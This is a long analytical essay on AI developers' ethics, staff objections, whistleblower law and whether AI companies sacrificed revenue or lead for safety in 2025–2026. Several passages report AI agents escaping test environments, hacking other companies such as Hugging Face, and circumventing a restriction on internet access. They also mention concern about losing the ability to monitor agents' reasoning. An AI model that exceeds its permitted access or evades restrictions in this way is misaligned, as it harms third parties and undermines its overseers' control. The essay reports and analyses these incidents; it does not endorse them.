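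In self-serving reasoning, people recognize the moral question but judge the evidence by whether it supports the answer they want. Suppose the team reruns the test and gets one failure in 400. The staff scrutinize the first test but not the second, then report a failure rate of 0.25%. Combining the two tests would give about 0.9%. Nobody has lied, and each doubt about the first test may be reasonable, but the staff were biased in scrutinizing only the result they disliked. People who own shares have an obvious reason to prefer the rerun, but so does someone who believes the model will help find new medicines.

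These problems need different remedies. If people have stopped noticing the moral question, asking who could get hurt may be enough. That won't help much with self-serving reasoning, because people will already have a comfortable answer. Deciding before the first test how many runs will count would work better.

### What developers report

Between February and October 2022, researchers interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world. Thirty-two could describe specific ethical problems in their field, and only three were unaware of any ethical debates in it. Twenty-seven had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model in the previous five years.

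Fifteen developers had asked trusted colleagues for help with such a problem or said they would, and eleven named their managers. Nine said they had nowhere to go. None had consulted a code of ethics or would consult one. Four had a view of what was right but could not act on it, and three of them left their team or company as a result. The fourth stayed, partly because the team had handled other problems well.

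Most of the developers could discuss ethics in general, but they often saw their own choices as purely technical, which fits the idea of ethical fading. One said there was no time to think about ethics, only to check that the work was legal before the race continued. Another described colleagues who thought it might be unethical to hold back a model that could be saving lives. These are memories and opinions from people who volunteered to talk about ethics, and the interviews ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. We can't use them to estimate how often developers give way under pressure.

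In the 2018 study that Mittelstadt cites, McNamara and colleagues tested whether a professional code changes how people respond to ethical problems. They gave 11 ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code. The instruction made no observable difference to their answers. It was only a brief reminder before hypothetical cases, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a code that an employer enforces.

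Developers may also lack the power to act on what they notice. Widder and colleagues collected concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees in 2023, ranging from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because of their employers' incentives or because their own circumstances made it risky to object. Also that year, Widder and Nafus found that dividing software into modules distances developers from the software's effects and makes them feel like suppliers of a part. A developer in that position could be willing to object but not know what to object to.

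### Whether the experiments refute character

Some philosophers use experiments like Darley and Batson's to argue against virtue ethics, a position called situationism. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that people explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better, and that character traits as we normally think of them may not exist. John Doris's more moderate 2002 book *Lack of Character* argues that people do have stable traits, but that these are much narrower than "honest" or "brave". For example, an engineer may always be honest about her expenses and still slant a test report.

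Darley and Batson mention a 1928 finding that someone who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in another. If traits are that narrow, a tester who reports small faults every week may mostly get better at reporting small faults. Her company would do better to rehearse the situation it worries about, for instance by having her practise asking a senior executive to postpone a launch.

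Defenders of virtue reply that real virtue is rare. Aristotle considered it difficult to achieve, so the average behaviour of 40 students can't refute it. The Zurich experiment gives this reply some support. Of the 98 people who made ten decisions without a market, 21 turned down even the full 20 francs every time. But their consistency covered only an hour or so and one kind of choice, and some may simply have cared a lot about leprosy.

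This reply preserves the theory but makes it much harder to rely on in practice. If only a fifth of people resist modest temptations, a company with thousands of employees can't expect most of them to be virtuous, and it can't easily tell which ones are.

Good character includes choosing and shaping one's situation. A prudent tester who knows she may give in to pressure on launch day arranges months earlier for an outside evaluator to receive her results automatically. Doris similarly thinks it is wiser to avoid a tempting situation than to trust yourself to resist it.

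Defenders of character and governance reformers nearly agree on this point. A developer still needs some concern for other people to bind herself in advance, but she can do it when she is under little pressure, which is much easier than showing courage during launch week.

### From students to AI companies

An AI developer near a launch differs from these participants in ways that could make her either more or less likely to act ethically. She may own shares worth far more than the few francs or euros in these experiments, and she may lose friends or her career if she objects. But she also has more time than a seminarian in an alley, expert colleagues to consult, and possibly a written record that could embarrass her later. The harm she might prevent is also much greater than the death of a mouse that would have died anyway.

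The online experiments were large, but they don't closely resemble work at an AI company. About 39% of the participants in Huber and colleagues' study were students and 34% worked full time, and they competed against strangers for small sums. The seminarians may be a closer match for a company that recruits people for its mission, because they too had chosen work that was supposed to help others. Even so, most of those who were late walked past the man.

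The direction of the results is therefore more likely to carry over to developers than the size. Being rushed and feeling powerless probably make developers less likely to object, while competition itself seems to have a small and uncertain effect on people's morals. There is no good basis for saying that 10% or 60% of developers would speak up.

Requiring unanimous approval can make even unreliable character useful. Suppose each person has a one-in-four chance of refusing to approve a dangerous launch, roughly the share who resisted in several of these experiments. If one executive decides, the chance of stopping the launch is 25%. If eight people must all approve it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). The real figure would be lower because people in the same meeting influence one another, but requiring them to write down their decisions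 before anyone spoke would probably raise it.

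## Can employees who object change what their company does?

A developer who objects to a launch usually has to persuade people who can overrule her. If she fails, she can keep arguing or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and he thought each affects the other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might quit. But the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, and then nobody argues their case. Loyalty keeps some of them there longer, which gives them more time to push for change.

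Employees who stay and object can also fail to change what their company does. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in the 1960s without resigning. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, expected their objections and discounted them. Colleagues may similarly discount a safety researcher who always asks for another week of testing.

Staff can change what their own company does. Slowing the industry is harder, because a rival may take on whatever work the company drops.

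### Where staff get their bargaining power

Staff get much of their bargaining power from the competition for skilled researchers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls the track record of staff objections and public criticism remarkable given the modest effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys".

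Developers also know about failed tests that outsiders never hear of. The public may trust a warning more when it comes from someone who would profit from silence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, later pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested.

One employee's threat to resign rarely costs a company enough to make it delay a launch. Suppose losing a senior researcher costs $10 million in hiring and lost time. In the earlier example, waiting six weeks to fix a fault cost a company $1.5 billion, so 150 researchers would have to leave before rushing the launch cost as much as waiting. If managers think only one in four would carry out the threat, 600 would have to make it. These numbers are invented and leave out bad publicity, but they help explain why employees have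 more influence in groups. Enough OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 to reach that number, but they wanted their chief executive back and weren't trying to stop a launch.

Unvested shares weaken the bargaining power of employees who object, because they may lose those shares if they quit. Confidentiality terms make it risky for them to tell the public what they know. If they are easy to replace, managers lose little by letting them go.

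Few tech workers have a union to organise a joint threat. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the law professor Kate Andrias writes that 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and only 1.3% of those in professional and technical services. She says the usual explanation is that well-paid tech workers identify with management and the company's mission. But she adds that people who chose their careers to benefit society can feel betrayed when their employer harms it, and that this can bring them together.

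The automation of AI research may be the greatest long-term threat to employees' influence, so those who intend to use their bargaining power may have only a few years to do it.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Andrias writes that staff also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

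The protest is the best evidence that employees who object can reverse a company's decision. Google changed both a contract and a policy in response, although no accident or new law had forced it to act. Most of the protesters also stayed at the company.

Reversing the decision also cost Google fairly little, because the Pentagon contract was tiny next to its revenue, whereas holding back a frontier model can cost billions. Other contractors continued the work, so the protest affected Google more than it affected military AI.

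The policy didn't last either, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Andrias reports that in April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. The following month, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain decided to unionise, partly because of military contracts. A union might help because it would still exist after the company reversed a concession, whereas the people who sign a letter often disperse once they have won.

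### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In May 2024, the company said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from such agreements.

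OpenAI did change its policy, and Kokotajlo's refusal was probably necessary for that. His refusal wasn't enough on its own, since OpenAI gave way only after reporters made the terms public. The change affected what former staff could say about releases, not the releases themselves.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce bans on criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they didn't find these channels reassuring.

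The letter can't have caused OpenAI's reversal on exit terms, because the reversal came first. The letter helped start a debate about whistleblower law, and lawmakers later took up several of its ideas. Nobody has shown how much of that legislation would have happened without it.

Jan Leike's resignation that spring is a better example of how leaving can remove a source of restraint, because OpenAI then disbanded the safety team he had helped lead. The company said it was spreading the team's work across other groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to his criticism by saying it would be fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases, but they named no release that they would delay. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

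### A letter that the companies endorsed

Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 got a lot of attention. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which the company was starting to test. OpenAI went ahead with the tests, and neither resignation visibly changed a release. Each company lost someone who might have argued for caution internally, although Sharma and Hitzig evidently thought they could do more good elsewhere.

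Five months later, a far larger group spoke up without resigning. One version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signers, and Fortune later counted more than 1,300. The signers acknowledged that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They also wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

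Many employees signed the letter, but it wasn't directed against their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's co-founders. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter highly and pointed out that it asked for preparations, not for anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could therefore all sign it.

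This breadth made the letter useful to lawmakers, who could see that concern reached well beyond a few dissidents. It also meant that companies could agree with the letter without giving anything up. The letter changed the debate, but not on its own. Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

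As a rough test, a letter is a protest rather than a consensus if managers would have preferred that it not exist. By that test, the 13 signers of 2024 were protesting, and most of the 1,171 probably weren't.

### Coxon's resignation and what followed

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

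Two senior colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Irish Times reported that staff at several companies then urged executives to pause development.

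Within a week, Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman had pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. Coxon's resignation is only one possible explanation. The July hack had already alarmed researchers and executives. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Amodei's 3,800-word essay appeared only days after the resignation, so he may well have been working on it already.

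Coxon probably affected when the concerns were heard and how many people heard them. Members of Congress from both parties responded, and colleagues who had shared their worries only in private chats began to speak openly. These responses don't amount to changing a release. His departure also didn't clearly make Anthropic less cautious, because he worked on training. The company lost someone who helped build its models, while the colleagues best placed to argue for safety stayed.

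It is harder to judge whether Hubinger and Marks have much influence. Anthropic deserves credit for tolerating their warnings, since many employers would have fired them. But the warnings do the company little harm as long as training continues, and tolerating them supports its reputation for candour. Hubinger and Marks could be persuading executives in private, or they could be the official doubters Hirschman described.

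The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is meant to turn this kind of individual worry into collective pressure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it the same week Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged employees who stay to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition is a sensible response to the weakness of individual resignations, but its membership is unclear, and it has not yet won a publicly documented change in any company's plans.

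### When the company removes the objectors

Managers can also get rid of critics who want to stay. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

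Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three more people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July hack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

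OpenAI disputed this, saying that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* also quotes the company's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Wiblin cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the firings grew out of a leak investigation. The researchers deny leaking anything to the press, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence.

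The firings could discourage other employees whatever the real reason was. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff would have to guess what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal. An employee who can't tell a breach of confidentiality from an unwelcome safety warning may keep quiet. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with outside assessors, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked it to do.

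They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise about embedded evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models. The company said it agreed with their recommendations but stood by the dismissals. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

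Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon that promise altogether. But the researchers' influence is uncertain, because Altman made the promise before the firings and OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord.

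### The warnings of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted their companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates.

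OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model. Six days later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. If the spokesperson was referring to the same delay, the company had decided on it before the article appeared, so the article can't have caused it, though the same staff may have argued for it privately.

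Politicians responded quickly to the warnings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. But anonymity had let the employees speak, and they couldn't easily testify without losing it.

A company that agrees not to release a model can still use it internally, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees who object only to public release might therefore get what they asked for without making anyone much safer.

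### What whistleblower law covers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They do little to help a tester who finds a danger that no law forbids. The signers of the 2024 letter complained about this gap, and newer laws fill part of it.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious AI safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
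| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force, with AI Act breaches expressly covered since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Pending in Congress |

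SB 53 matters most for the gap because it covers some dangers that break no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. An employee who reasonably believes her company poses such a danger can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

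An engineer who notices a danger while working on training code may fall outside the act because safety isn't part of her job. The act's list of recipients also leaves out reporters and private assessors such as METR. Someone in Korbak's position might have a claim over warnings he gave his superiors, but would find it harder to rely on the act for what he told METR.

EU law protects more kinds of worker, but generally only when they report a breach of the law. The AI Act indirectly helps workers who report dangers, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger that a developer ignores may be evidence of a breach. Workers normally have to report to the company or an authority before going public, unless, for instance, the danger is imminent or the authority fails to act. These protections may be of little practical help to a researcher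 in San Francisco.

The federal bill would extend whistleblower protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a separate House draft that combined whistleblower protection with a three-year block on state laws about model development. Lawmakers who value employees' warnings would have to decide whether federal protection was worth weaker state rules.

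Better laws would encourage more employees to speak up, but they wouldn't make companies act on the warnings. A court might compensate a tester two years after her dismissal, long after the model she warned about went on sale. A warning can affect the launch only if it reaches someone who can stop the launch in time.

### Evidence that would settle it

Public protests give a biased picture of what staff can achieve. If a researcher persuades her manager to delay a launch, she has no reason to write an open letter, and outsiders may never hear about the delay. The public cases therefore include too many failures of private persuasion. But companies also like to describe decisions they made for other reasons as responses to staff concerns.

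OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. This is probably the closest recent example of staff stopping a release, but the halt followed months of security incidents, so the company might have halted the rollout anyway.

More convincing evidence would be a dated record showing that a company decided to release a model, employees organised an objection, and the company reversed its decision, with no accident, lawsuit or customer complaint in between that could explain the reversal. An evaluator working inside the company could keep such a record, but it would also need to include the objections that failed, because a few reversals would be weak evidence if managers had overruled a hundred other objections. It would help to know whether the objectors still worked there a year later.

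Anthropic's draft federal bill could provide a smaller test of employees' influence. Wiblin urged the company's employees to oppose the draft, and by the end of November Amodei had said that states should mostly remain free to set stricter rules. Critics outside the company had attacked the bill just as loudly, so we can't tell from the change alone who persuaded him, though internal messages from October might show it.

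## Have companies given up revenue or a lead for safety?

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

A claim that a company gave up revenue or a lead for safety is easier to judge if we know what the company lost, since it loses nothing by delaying a product that wasn't ready. It also matters whether the company acted before or after an incident, because even an indifferent company has reasons to be careful after a public accident, and outsiders need some way to check the dates. A company loses less by pausing when its rivals have paused too, and a pause means less if the company soon reverses it. This evidence is about individual companies, and it supports conclusions about the industry only when several companies hold back together.

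### Releases that went ahead

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing its models for serious dangers. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that staff and outside testers now had only days. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, released two years earlier, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

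OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that put thousands of fixed questions to a model, which software can run overnight, but less convincing for dangers that people find only by experimenting with a model for weeks. OpenAI could have answered its critics by running the shorter tests on GPT-4 and showing that they caught the same problems as the longer ones.

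That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The company was in effect planning for the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Anthropic's record in 2025 was mixed. In its 2023 framework, it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision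 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level. The company had therefore replaced the promise before it could delay a launch. However, it did add real protections to the model, and it had published both the old and new policies, so readers could compare them.

A few months earlier, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team worried that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei put the launch at risk by telling staff to take as long as they needed to find out, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The model turned out to be less dangerous than they feared, so Anthropic probably lost little by checking, but Amodei couldn't have known that when he agreed to wait.

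### Four months without a general release

Anthropic's strongest claim to have given up a lead for safety is its handling of Mythos, a class of models that are very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It had the first Mythos model in February 2026 but didn't release the class generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

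The partners' use of Mythos shows that it worked, so Anthropic wasn't simply waiting to finish the product. The danger was mainly to strangers whose systems an attacker might break into, and customers have little reason to pay to prevent that kind of harm. Anthropic also acted months before the AI hacking incidents that became public in the summer.

Later events suggest that Anthropic could have given up a lot by waiting. By October, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic had first had Mythos about eight months earlier and had withheld it from most customers for four of those months. But this is only one skill, and holding Mythos back may have slowed other developers who would have learned from its answers.

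Mowshowitz suspects that hidden considerations forced some of Anthropic's costly decisions, and limited computing capacity could be one such consideration. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve a very large model to everyone in March, a limited release cost it much less than Amodei implies. The partner programme may also have earned the company money and goodwill. Anthropic's records of spare capacity and waiting customers that spring would show how much it gave up.

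The restraint also worked imperfectly. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April. In June, soon after the general release, the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, which customers were already using. The suspension was still in effect a week later, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*.

Some of Anthropic's other sacrifices are easier to verify. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it lost Pentagon contracts because of its dispute with the US Department of War. Any biologist with an account can test its safeguards against biological misuse, which are so strict that biologists joke about them. Amodei says rivals sometimes use this strictness to win customers. These decisions limit who uses Anthropic's models and for what, but they do little to slow development of the next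 model.

### Pauses after accidents

Most of the restraint in 2026 followed incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause didn't keep a new flagship model from customers for long.

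Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. A mistake in setting up its cybersecurity tests had let models reach real computer systems. Anthropic also suspended some of those tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

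Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had bad goals, though it later retreated from that letter. If the mistake had affected only the tests, the company could have fixed them and carried on training. It paused some training as well, so it was either worried about the models' behaviour or afraid that its training systems had a similar flaw.

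Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse broke into another company during a test. Zuckerberg may have delayed the model because he thought it was dangerous, but the delay also helped him argue that companies can make these decisions without being told to. Outsiders would need the original launch date and the test results to judge how much Meta gave up.

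Later that month, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, until it had better safeguards. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had worried its researchers, which was due out in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI said it had to balance capability against unauthorized behaviour.

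OpenAI may have had both ethical and commercial reasons for giving up its October launch. It arguably listened to its researchers at a time when it badly needed revenue. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, and no bank wants one entering another company's systems. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so customers waited at most about two months longer for a new model. OpenAI's sales were reportedly flat in October and November, and the lack of an October launch may have contributed.

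### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from improving and running models to safety and security work, and it was now moving more than 100 others. It would also wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on more capable models.

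Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was holding back general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It had also limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. Much of the other work was meant to prevent theft. Anthropic had set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive model weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It was also reviewing its training data to improve the model's behaviour.

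According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The summer pauses did follow specific incidents, which by then had shown everyone in the industry what could go wrong.

The sceptics' best point is that Anthropic's customers barely noticed the delays. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches writes that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, but also notes that the company has steadily released new products.

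The delay itself is probably real. Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus on 26 October, and even Tech Trenches believes the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The reasons are less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus attributed the delay to the risk of theft. By the end of November, Amodei was also citing the model's alignment as a main reason.

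Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway, which would make the "pause" part of the normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That is somewhat reassuring, but an employee who saw only part of the schedule might not know the pause was fake.

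METR's researchers may have seen the original schedule, because they were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and the company had decided on the delay by 26 October. If they did, they could confirm the planned start date without revealing anything about the model. Anthropic's permanent evaluators could do the same in future, although Mowshowitz says they are not getting the full employee-like access that the company promised. Such checks matter because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic wrote in June in a passage quoted by The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

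The table puts the main decisions side by side.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Did an incident come first? | What outsiders could check | What rivals did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing, 2025 | Testing time | No | Testers knew their own deadlines | Kept releasing models | OpenAI defended the change |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An earlier promise | No | Both versions of the policy | Kept releasing models | Anthropic called the promise outdated |
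| Anthropic limits Mythos, February–June 2026 | Four months of general sales | No public one | Partners used the model | Narrowed its lead, Amodei believes | General release with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks of some training | Yes | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Anthropic also paused some training | Training resumed |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer | Several weeks of some training | Yes | Little beyond Anthropic's account | OpenAI also paused some training | The pause was temporary |
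| Meta delays a Muse model | An earlier launch | Order unclear | Little beyond Meta's account | OpenAI and Anthropic released models | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | An unstated amount of training | Yes | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | New models by late November |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | An October launch | Yes | The launch didn't happen | Anthropic released new models | GPT-6.2 by late November |
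| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | None specific, says Amodei | A prospectus confirms a delay, but not its dates | OpenAI and Google had just released models | Continues until at least January |

### How much six weeks costs

Amodei calls the delay very substantial, given how short leads in the industry are. He says in a footnote that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The table shows how much of a lead the delay would use up if rivals carried on as before. The last column assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic makes up two of the six weeks.

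| Lead before the delay | Share lost if Anthropic makes up no time | Share lost if it makes up two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | All of it | 92% |
| 2 months | 69% | 46% |
| 3 months | 46% | 31% |
| 6 months | 23% | 15% |

If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, the delay could put the company behind, which would make it a much braver decision than it looks. But RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, the delay would barely change Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI, though it would still help Google.

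METR estimated that Anthropic's speed of progress had roughly doubled in a year, which makes the delay look smaller. At the new speed, if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year entirely, the remaining 46 would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and even the lowest figure gives about 60 weeks. Anthropic can therefore give up part of its lead and still advance faster than it did before it started calling for a slowdown. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower.

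The immediate financial cost is probably modest. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks, but it kept selling its existing models throughout. If the new model would have raised sales by 10% in its first six weeks, launching it six weeks late would cost about $800 million. The 10% is a guess, and the loss wouldn't arrive for months. Moving 100 people costs at least $40 million a year in pay, using Karpf's figure of about $400,000 for entry-level jobs. Their pay matters less than the work they would otherwise have done, since few people can do it.

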